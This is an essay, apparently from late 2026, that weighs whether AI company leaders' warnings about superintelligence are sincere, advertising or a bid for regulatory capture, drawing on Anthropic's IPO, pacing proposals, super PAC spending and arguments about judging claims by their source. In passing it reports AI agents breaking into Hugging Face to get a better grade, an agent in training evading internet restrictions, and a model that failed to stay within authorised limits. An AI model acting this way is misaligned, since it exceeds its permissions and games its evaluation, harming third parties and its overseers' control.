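A rule that applies equally to every firm can favour the largest ones if compliance has a fixed cost. Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an outside evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. That is $200 million a year, or about a quarter of 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was $81 billion at the end of October, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. The same contract would cost a company with annual sales of $400 million half its revenue.

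But that company is unlikely to need such a contract. The legislation Amodei proposed in November would cover only developers whose models are among the most capable. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, complains in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that such rules let the incumbents "close the club behind them". But firms that want to build such models already have to spend billions on computers, which keeps out far more of them than the evaluators' fees would.

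The capture argument is stronger for open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run it. These models are winning business from Anthropic and OpenAI because they are cheaper, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. Amodei wants the authorities to be able to stop models that are too capable for their level of security. If security includes protecting the weights from theft, a developer who gives them away can't comply. Amodei may still be right that nobody should publish the weights of a very dangerous model, since nobody can take them back. But his company, Anthropic, would gain from the rule, and Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, has grounds to point out that Anthropic depends on keeping its own models closed.

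Other parts of the proposal fit poorly with the capture theory. Large companies usually prefer one weak national law to 50 state laws, and want compliance with it to protect them from lawsuits. Amodei asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also said that a company that obeyed the law should still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness, whereas Baker suspected that the warnings were meant to win protection from liability. Amodei also wants officials to be able to halt training at AI companies, including his own. These are only proposals, and they have little effect on Anthropic unless Congress adopts them, but a company using warnings for its own gain would have proposed rules that were easier on itself.

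### Where the two explanations conflict

If the warnings are advertising, we should expect a company to issue them before it raises money, keep releasing models as fast as it can, and quietly resist any enforceable law, because an agency could hold back the next model, which investors had paid for. Its small competitors would benefit as well, because when Altman says that AI could end the world, every start-up selling AI looks more impressive without paying for the publicity.

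A company seeking protective rules would likely take its warnings to lawmakers, along with draft legislation, whether or not it needed money at the time. It would likely favor rules that cost newcomers more than they cost the company itself. It could tolerate a general slowdown, and might even welcome one that stopped others from catching up. But it would have to frighten officials enough to regulate the industry without frightening them into closing it.

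A large company might use warnings both to market its products and to capture its regulator, since its marketing and lobbying departments don't always agree. But a critic who switches between these explanations can account for anything the company does. He can say the warnings were only marketing if Anthropic opposes a law, and that it is capturing the regulator if it supports the law. To avoid this, he has to say beforehand how he would expect a company that believed its own warnings to act. Such a company would presumably slow down at least somewhat when its competitors didn't, and let outsiders check that it had.

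### The September essay and the share sales

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He was alarmed by the Hugging Face attack and by much faster AI progress since the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI systems helping to build their successors. He proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of employees, and that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The governments of those countries would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

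Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. That lets other people watch what the company does, but it doesn't slow the company down, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". By his own account, then, Anthropic would lose nothing to its rivals if everyone slowed down together, so his call for a joint slowdown doesn't tell us much about whether he means it.

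Hindustan Times went further, arguing that none of his proposals would seriously hurt Anthropic because its existing models were already more than intelligent enough for most business customers. It said a pause might even help the company if the pause also held back cheaper open-source developers.

Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei within a day, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, within two. Kinzinger found this suspicious. "Rivals don't agree that fast unless the deal is good for all of them," he wrote. He is probably right, but a deal can be good for all of them without being a racket. Two shopkeepers who hate working on Sundays might each stay open only because the other does, and both would support a Sunday closing law as soon as anyone proposed it. Likewise, companies that were frightened of their own race would agree just as quickly as companies that wanted a cartel.

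The agreement was also less sudden and less complete than it looked. Altman said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised to let evaluators in, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that neither endorsed the whole plan.

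The most cartel-like part of the plan is its need for a waiver from competition law. Companies that agree on how slowly to improve their products are doing what such laws exist to prevent. Ten months earlier, El Louadi (2025) had argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that dominant firms present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety and so gain immunity from antitrust rules. The request for a waiver looks like what he predicted, but anyone who seriously wanted competitors to slow down together would also need one. Its terms would matter a great deal, because permission to discuss safety tests is much narrower than permission to agree on release dates.

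The timing also made people suspicious. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the common readings of the essay. Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, on 19 November. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it had given investors earlier that month (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, compared with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares ended their first day at $97.17.

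OpenAI filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public but has not yet done so. On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman said in an interview that it would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public because of everything happening with safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). In the same interview he called a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade "unacceptable" (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI's Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety*). So of the two companies, only Anthropic warned the public and then sold it shares that autumn.

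In September, financial commentators mostly treated the warnings as a problem for Anthropic's sale. Hindustan Times thought that the banks handling the sale might postpone it or lower the valuation. Brad Gerstner, whose firm had invested in Anthropic, wrote that "the market knows how to price risk", which is how investors talk about drawbacks. The high price in November shows that the warnings didn't ruin the sale, but not that they helped, since revenue had grown thirteenfold and would have attracted buyers anyway. Nvidia also bought shares, in a separate private sale of $26 billion, but presumably not because its chief executive believed predictions of armageddon, which he had called irresponsible.

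Anthropic also had a legal reason to mention catastrophe to investors. John Coffee, an expert in securities law at Columbia, told Hindustan Times that disclosing the risks limits a company's liability for fraud if disaster strikes. A careful lawyer will list every possible disaster in a prospectus, whether or not the executives worry about it. The warnings in these documents are therefore poor evidence of either sincerity or hype.

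### Why a company that believed it would keep going

Baker's main objection is that if executives believed their own warnings, they would close their companies. He imagines a fertiliser company discovering that its product could give millions of people cancer. We would expect it to stop making the product, he says. If it issued a warning and kept shipping the fertiliser, we would conclude that its conduct was inconsistent with its warning.

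Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build the technology first and that its benefits are enormous, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop."

The fertiliser analogy fails in one respect. When the fertiliser company closes, its poison disappears from the market, but if Anthropic closed, OpenAI and Google would carry on and would probably hire many of its staff. Suppose four companies are equally likely to be the first to build a dangerous superintelligence. If one closes, the other three are still racing, so the danger falls only to the extent that the race slows. If the company that closed was the most careful of the four, the danger could even increase.

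All four companies can use this argument, and each can sincerely believe that it is the careful one. The argument also supports the course that has made their founders rich. At most, it justifies staying in the race, not running at full speed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives another reason to doubt the promise to stop. He sees no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or of why he would find out in time if he were wrong.

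Anthropic's safety policy used to contain a more specific promise, to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The company dropped this pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. This follows from the argument about the four companies, but it also means that Anthropic is less bound to stop as the race gets closer. The promise in the November essay is much harder to trigger, because a company can find out by testing a particular model that its safeguards are inadequate, but it is hard to imagine a test that would persuade Amodei that safe AI is impossible in general.

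### What the companies gave up

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 probably cost it a good deal. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. After an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access in September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

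A company that only wanted to sound dangerous wouldn't have needed to do any of this. But a company whose software has just broken into another firm has good reasons to pause even if nobody there worries about superintelligence, just as carmakers hold back cars with unreliable brakes. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI takes its immediate control problems seriously, and weaker evidence of what its executives think about extinction. Its decision not to sell shares in 2026 is weaker evidence still, because the New York Times had already reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until the next year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI will not go public this year* (2026).

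Anthropic gave up the most in November, when it postponed the start of training for its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reported the delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted it, so the delay is better evidence of general concern than OpenAI's pauses. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four new models since the middle of October and showed no sign of waiting. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. The delay was in line with what Sacks had said in September, that companies which thought it important to slow down should just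 do so.

Anthropic is doing less on its own than it wants all AI companies to do together. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make the next one more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. One would expect this difference from a company that worries about both the danger and losing to competitors.

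There are reasons to discount the November measures. Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the share sale, so unless investors had learned of it earlier, it can't have deterred anyone who bought at $83. He also paused new frontier releases until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse, but the company had released two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier that month. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the next model would have been ready for training in November anyway.

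The embedded evaluators are supposed to be able to check such things. Mowshowitz thinks the companies haven't given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. The American Conservative also questions the independence of METR, the research organisation Amodei named as an example. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding has come from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties don't make METR's findings wrong, but they mean the public has to rely on a rather small circle of people for evidence about how much Anthropic has sacrificed.

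Amodei claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't. Events in 2026 support his view. In February Anthropic freed itself from a commitment that might have forced it to stop, and in November it slowed down voluntarily. Its executives seem willing to give up something for safety, as long as they decide how much and when.

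### Frightening people as a business plan

Many defenders think the critics attribute to the companies a plan that no sensible business would adopt. The blog Astral Codex Ten says these corporate plots would be "incredibly dumb" if they were real. It also argues that independent experts are just as worried, and that several of the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies.

The warnings do create legal trouble. A coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Knowledge is normally difficult to prove in such a case, but the essays that executives have published over the years will help to prove it. Sacks has said that Anthropic could face the "mother of all product-liability lawsuits" if its warnings come true.

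Politics could hurt the companies even more. Kinzinger traces much of the public anger at data centres to two years of frightening talk from the industry. Hindustan Times warned that further alarm could lead politicians to pause AI development and freeze data centre construction. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure, including data centres, with about $70 billion due within a year. It would be in serious trouble if it still owed that money and the government wouldn't let it use the computers. A company trying to capture its regulator needs the right amount of fear, but nobody can control the amount once the public is frightened.

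This is a strong reply to the idea of a deliberate plot, but companies do adopt bad plans. Each company may also gain from saying alarming things that hurt the industry as a whole. If Altman's predictions bring an investor to OpenAI, OpenAI keeps the money, while Google, Meta and everyone else who builds data centres share the public's anger. So far, the alarm hasn't visibly damaged Anthropic's sales. By the end of September it had more than 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, up from around 1,500 in 2025.

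The plot theory is weakest in the case of Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation set off the alarm in September. Anthropic was then about two months from the largest share sale in its history, and it is hard to see why the company would have wanted a former employee to tell the world that it was gambling with people's lives. Wilcox points out that a communications firm called DEY was seeking interviews for Coxon, so he did have professional help with the publicity.

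## The case that the larger incentive is to dismiss the risk

Dean Baker assumed that a fertiliser company would stop selling a product that caused cancer, but the cigarette companies kept selling theirs. In December 1953 their executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, worried that new scientific findings would lead the government to curb smoking. Kayser-Bril (2026) recounts in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that they decided against attacking the findings directly and instead kept asking for more evidence.

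A company that casts doubt on evidence that its product is harmful can keep selling it, without proving it safe, for as long as the government waits to act. The historian Naomi Oreskes has traced this method from tobacco to fossil fuels. Some people who defend the warnings about superintelligence think AI companies have much more to gain from it than safety researchers have to gain from grants. If they are right, critics who ask only who profits from alarm are overlooking the larger financial incentive.

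### Baum looks for the tobacco method in AI

Seth Baum, who runs a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, examined this possibility in 2018. He used the term "politicized skepticism" for doubt that someone voices in public to gain something other than a better understanding of the matter. An example is a person who questions the danger of superintelligence mainly to keep regulators away, rather than because the arguments seem weak to him. Baum admits that this is hard to tell apart from ordinary scepticism, since the same person can have both motives.

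Baum had several reasons to expect companies to exploit doubt about the risk. Some of the world's richest companies were trying to build general AI, and if it was profitable they would want to protect it from regulation. Many people already had sincere doubts that the companies could use. Those doubts would be hard to dispel because nobody can run safety tests on a machine that doesn't exist, whereas climate scientists can measure warming and explain it with fairly simple physics. The people who know the technology best are also the ones building it, which Baum compares to leaving research on smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow the tobacco.

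Baum found three kinds of early example. Some academics seemed to play down superintelligence to protect their field, which had lost funding before when its grand predictions failed. Peter Bentley, for instance, urged the public to marvel at the specialists who build AI rather than fear the technology. Some public intellectuals had a broader argument to defend. The psychologist Steven Pinker's doubts fit his account of human progress, though Baum knew of no document that showed Pinker's motives. The third kind came from company leaders, and Baum named Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook.

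More direct evidence about the academics comes from *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021). It reports that after a paper discussed how someone might deliberately design a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted its writers with concerns about how it might affect future funding for AI research. This is one anecdote, from a computer scientist who thinks the sceptics are dangerously wrong, but it does show people objecting to a warning because of money.

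Baum did not claim that the sceptics behaved like the tobacco industry. They ran no advertising campaigns and mostly didn't attack the people they disagreed with. Of 45 projects in a survey of attempts to build general AI, only two dismissed concerns about its risks. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, a summary of his paper, concludes that people sometimes used doubts about superintelligence politically, "but not to nearly the same extent" as doubts about climate change.

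The survey is less reassuring than it sounds. ExxonMobil's own scientists confirmed that the climate was warming while the company's publicity cast doubt on it, so a worried research team can work for a company that tells the public not to worry. On the other hand, Baum's institute studies catastrophic risks and would have attracted more attention with a scandal. I think his restraint makes him more credible. <!-- -->

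### Huang, Zuckerberg and LeCun

Neither of the company leaders Baum named still fits his description well. In 2025 Schmidt co-wrote a paper that compared the race for superintelligence to nuclear rivalry. Zuckerberg said in July 2017 that people who drum up doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible". But in July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence was in sight, that Meta (as Facebook is now called) meant to build it, and that it would raise new safety concerns.

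Zuckerberg's business interest has changed since 2017. The public was then blaming Facebook for false news, and one observer whom Baum cites guessed that Zuckerberg wanted people to think of software as friendly and tame. Zuckerberg is now asking shareholders to pay for superintelligence, so he can't easily tell them it is impossible. He can still gain by persuading governments that it is safe enough to leave to Meta.

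Jensen Huang's financial interest is easier to see. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if the AI companies slowed down, and it could lose foreign sales if the tighter export controls that Anthropic wants on advanced chips were adopted. When Huang calls predictions of armageddon irresponsible, he is defending Nvidia's revenue, though he may have other reasons too.

But Huang's behaviour doesn't fit well with the theory that warnings of doom are good advertising. Nvidia profits from spending on AI no matter which company attracts the customer, so if frightening people sold AI, Huang would have as good a reason as anyone to do it. Either he isn't following his financial interest, or he thinks the warnings do the industry more harm than good.

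Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. In 2023 he told the BBC that the fear of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was giving away the weights of its models and didn't want governments to stop it. He has since left to start a company developing an alternative to today's language models. The company would benefit if investors lost faith in those models, but it wouldn't obviously benefit if they stopped worrying about extinction.

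LeCun has also given a reason for his view, and Meta's share price has no bearing on whether he is right. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as a social species, and that intelligence alone doesn't produce this desire. They concluded that a very clever machine wouldn't want to take over unless somebody built that desire into it. Bostrom answers that a machine could seek power without wanting it for its own sake, because power would help it achieve almost any other goal. OpenAI's agents provide some evidence for Bostrom's view, since nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, but breaking into a website to get a better grade is far less extreme than overthrowing humanity.

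### What companies told lawmakers

Before Altman signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, his company, OpenAI, had privately argued to European officials that GPT-3, then its best-known model, was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI made the argument in a paper it sent them in 2022, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, as Time magazine revealed in June 2023. The French developer Mistral wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models, and in November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding rules for such models.

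This is ordinary lobbying against expensive rules, and it isn't quite what Baum was looking for. The draft Act made "high-risk" a legal category for uses such as screening job applicants. OpenAI could deny that GPT-3 belonged in that category and still believe that a superintelligence might kill everyone.

The 2024 fight over California's SB 1047 was closer to the subject. State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that Congress should deal with these risks, a position that is consistent with the danger being real. Anthropic asked for changes, then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

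Kayser-Bril thinks the tobacco comparison gets the industry's behavior backwards. In his view, AI executives talk about future catastrophe to distract politicians from harms that have already happened, such as discrimination and deepfakes. He points out that official American and European papers from 2016 and 2021 didn't list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and then praised the industry's voluntary rules. He writes that some months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

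That order of events fits his theory, but it doesn't show that the warnings caused her to weaken the law. France and Germany had their own companies to protect, and lobbying against the Act began before the statement. Kayser-Bril also relies on the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which Musk signed and then ignored. The Future of Life Institute, a charity, published that letter, and the heads of OpenAI, Google and Meta didn't sign it.

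Left-wing critics have accused the technology industry both of countering fears about AI and of spreading them. Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco’s Playbook* (2023) argues that technology companies use friendly academics to protect their investments from fears about AI, including the fear that it could end human life. Three years later, Seymour argued in the same magazine that insiders spread that fear to attract investment. Different companies could be doing each of these things, but a critic has to say which companies are doing which.

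### The super PACs

Election spending is better documented. A super PAC is an American political committee that may spend unlimited sums on campaign advertising and must name its donors. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, began in August 2025 with a plan to spend $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would oppose politicians it saw as holding the AI industry back. The network wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws.

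A rival network, Public First, followed a few months later and supports stricter rules. Its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The table's fundraising figures are the networks' own claims, as reported by Axios in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The donor information for Leading the Future comes from Citation Needed's tracker, *Leading the Future*, and the election figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

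| | Leading the Future | Public First | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised, by its own account | over $140m by April 2026 | over $80m by June 2026 | Axios |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, $25m; Ben Horowitz, $25m; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25m together | Anthropic, $40m, not for use in elections | Citation Needed, Anthropic |
| Spent on the 2026 midterms | at least $54m | over $63m, by its own account | NDTV Profit |
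| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 | NDTV Profit |

Horowitz co-founded Andreessen's venture capital firm, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. They and Brockman's wife supplied $75 million of the $80.8 million that Citation Needed traced to Leading the Future's committees. The network's own totals are larger because they include nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. Leading the Future (2026) told the Federal Election Commission that it received $50.3 million in the last months of 2025, while the wider network claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of the year, according to NOTUS (2026).

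Public First's funding is less transparent. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that at least $5.5 million had reached its super PACs from anonymous donors through a nonprofit. The magazine noted that this is an odd arrangement for a group that campaigns for transparency at AI companies. Much of the $3.4 million that one of its super PACs raised in the spring of 2026 came from executives and employees of Anthropic, itself an AI company, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

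So the side that wanted light regulation did not outspend its opponents. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports that a separate CNBC count, covering federal races up to 20 October, also put the groups that wanted stronger safeguards slightly ahead, by $39 million to $34 million. Larger totals in the press can obscure this. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies and investors, but that includes money from both Anthropic and Andreessen.

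The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Fortune (2026) reported that Lasher told both companies he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

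The attack on Bores backfired on its funders. OpenAI's employees protested so strongly that Brockman dropped a second gift of $25 million. Leading the Future then put most of its general-election money into safe seats, which makes its 41 winners less impressive. It also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who publicly backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

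Even when both sides spend the same amount, opponents of a law need fewer allies than its supporters, because a bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto. The tobacco companies had the same advantage because they needed only delay. The industry also has other ways to reach officials. The Brennan Center (2025) found that much of the White House's July 2025 AI plan echoed industry lobbyists and avoided the subject of AI safety.

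### Which incentive is larger

The known donors to Leading the Future gave its committees about $81 million over the election cycle. Funders of AI safety expect to give roughly $1.85 billion in 2026 alone, more than 20 times as much. By that comparison, more of the money is on the side of the warnings.

The comparison isn't fair, because most safety money pays for research rather than persuasion, while the $81 million leaves out what the companies spend on lobbyists, trade associations and public relations staff. Nobody has published a total for that spending, and much of it has nothing to do with superintelligence. Dismissing a danger can also require no funding, as when an engineer simply never thinks about extinction.

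The amount people could lose is a better measure of their incentive than the amount they spend. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year in October 2026. A law that reduced it by 5% would cost the company about $4 billion a year, over twice what all the safety funders expect to give. Several companies could lose similar amounts, so the incentive to avoid strict regulation is almost certainly larger than the incentive to win a safety grant.

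But a company can oppose regulation without calling superintelligence a fantasy, and most of the leading ones do. They raise money by promising extraordinarily capable machines. Leading the Future bases its case on innovation and competition with China, and one of its main donors helps run a company whose chief executive signed the extinction statement. Tobacco companies, by contrast, did not have investors who hoped their product would prove powerful. This is probably why Baum's prediction has only partly come true. Money did arrive to fight regulation, but there has been no well-funded campaign to cast doubt on superintelligence.

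### Sceptics with reasons

Yampolskiy applies Upton Sinclair's remark to AI researchers, that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Many researchers do have salaries and shares that depend on AI's progress. But suppose Ruth, the computer scientist with the foundation grant, has a former classmate, Tom, who works for a chip maker and puts the risk of extinction at one in a thousand. The possible explanations for his estimate are much the same as in Ruth's case. His colleagues might have gradually persuaded him, for example, or the company might have hired him because he was already relaxed about AI. We learn just as little from these explanations about whether his estimate is right.

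Calling someone like Tom a denier, by analogy with smoking or climate change, assumes that the experts have settled the question. The scientific consensus Yampolskiy refers to is that of the AI safety community, and he argues that most AI researchers are the wrong experts because they don't specialise in safety. But people who aren't worried about a danger rarely make a career of studying it, so those who specialise in it will nearly always agree that it is real. Yampolskiy concedes that evidence about future superintelligence is weaker than evidence about existing systems, so he calls doubts about it scepticism and reserves "denial" for people who dismiss the harms of AI already in use.

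His own long list of the sceptics' arguments includes many technical ones. Some sceptics think that a machine can't keep improving itself, or that no clear path leads from current AI to general intelligence. Others expect progress to be gradual enough to leave time to prepare. The rapid progress of 2026 has made some of these objections harder to defend, particularly those about how far off general intelligence is, but even if the objections are wrong, the sceptics may have raised them in good faith.

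Some sceptics are not serving the interests of companies such as Nvidia. The tobacco companies raised doubts to avoid regulation, but many academics who find the extinction scenario far-fetched want more control over AI companies. AlgorithmWatch campaigns for this too, and objects that stories about superintelligence treat technological progress as inevitable. An artist writing for Tech Policy Press bases his doubts on how easily the systems break, and describes people at policy meetings apologising in case they sound like sceptics.

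Doubt about intelligent machines is also older than the present industry. In 2009, before any company was making billions from chatbots, a panel of the main American association of AI researchers was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, though its members did have their field's reputation to protect. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no such motive when he attacked the whole field in 1965, the year Good published his paper, and the AI researchers whose promises he mocked would have preferred him to stop.

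## The case for judging the argument apart from the speaker

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that arguing about who profits from a warning is mostly a waste of time. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer "No" to the question *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, but most of their argument would stand even if the answer were yes. AI chief executives might be trying to create hype, or to look like the good guys to worried researchers and lawmakers, but Yudkowsky and Soares write that questions about these motives "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave." They want readers to ask instead whether anyone can build an AI that stays friendly after it surpasses human intelligence.

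Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a claim is true or false solely because of where it came from. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of the chemist August Kekulé, who said he discovered the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. The dream was not evidence for or against the ring, so chemists had to test the idea.

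According to LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy*, criticizing a claim's origin is a fallacy only when the criticism is irrelevant to the claim. If a critic points out that MIRI needs donations, he can reasonably ask for more than its word, but he commits the fallacy if he concludes that superintelligence must be harmless. People can also commit the fallacy in support of a claim, such as by inferring that the danger is real because Geoffrey Hinton has nothing to gain from saying so.

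Yudkowsky and Soares don't quite keep to their own rule that motives don't bear on the facts. They point out that many worried people have no corporate incentives, among them respected academics, the late Pope and Lina Khan, who in 2023, as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance that AI kills everyone at perhaps 15 per cent. Under that rule, their lack of a motive is irrelevant too. Citing them is a fair reply to someone who has already made motives the issue, but it asks readers to trust their judgement. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that we can learn "a little" about how far to trust the executives from the profits to be made by warning.

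Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) followed the rule more strictly in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They rewrote three popular objections as numbered premises and conclusions, and gave little or no weight to who makes them. One objection is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, partly by attracting investment in AI. They found no evidence that the talk caused the investment, and thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had caused both.

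Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, the charity that published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. A reader can assess the point about ChatGPT without knowing this, but it is harder to assess which objections the paper leaves out. Swoboda and colleagues chose the three objections they believed were most popular in the media, and they acknowledge that there are others. The paper does not cover technical doubts, such as whether a machine can keep improving itself. A writer's employer could influence such a choice even if all the reasoning were sound.

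### When a listener has to take someone's word

In an earlier essay, *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky imagines a man named Arthur who thinks a surprising claim about rocks is 90 per cent likely to be true if a famous geologist simply asserts it, but gives a similar claim 10 per cent if it comes from a fourteen-year-old delinquent. When two people give Arthur their full arguments about physics, however, he can compare the arguments. Once he has followed an argument all the way through, knowing who made it adds very little, and the same should be true of knowing who paid for it.

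This only works if Arthur can assess the argument. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what a novice should do when two experts disagree and he can't check what they say. Someone who listens to a dispute about how training shapes an AI's goals may understand every sentence and still not know whether the experiments support the conclusion, or what objections another specialist would raise. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the listener can still use: how the experts argue, how many others agree with them, their credentials, their interests, and how often they have been right before. If only one expert has a reason to lie and the listener has no other evidence, Goldman thinks the listener should trust the other expert.

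Goldman worries less about one person's financial interest than about a bias shared by a whole research community. Its members might habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders to help them get funding, and a novice who asked a second member for confirmation would hear the same exaggeration.

Watching experts debate is of limited help in judging which of them knows more. Goldman thinks that an expert who keeps answering her opponent's points, while the opponent never answers hers, probably knows more, but he warns that practised debaters can seem better informed than they are. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, a forum post, expresses disbelief in homeopathy but says that a homeopath would probably sound more technically literate in a public debate.

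### How far to discount a speaker

Suppose a schoolteacher named Anna can't check the arguments about superintelligence, and at first thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is serious. Then she hears one person warn about it. How much she should change her mind depends on how likely that person would be to give the warning if the risk were serious, and how likely if it weren't. All the numbers in the table are invented.

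| Speaker | Warns if the risk is serious | Warns if it is not | Anna's belief after a warning | Anna's belief if the speaker doesn't warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| Earns money by warning | 95% | 80% | 12% | 3% |
| Loses by warning | 40% | 2% | 69% | 6% |

The figure of 47 per cent comes from counting warnings across 1,000 imagined situations like Anna's, in 100 of which the risk is serious. The speaker with no stake warns in 80 of those 100 and raises a false alarm in 90 of the other 900, so 80 of his 170 warnings, or 47 per cent, are correct. The speaker who earns money by warning gives 95 correct warnings and 720 false alarms, so about 12 per cent of the 815 are correct. The speaker who loses by warning often keeps quiet, but she gives only 18 false alarms for every 40 correct warnings, so 69 per cent of her warnings are correct.

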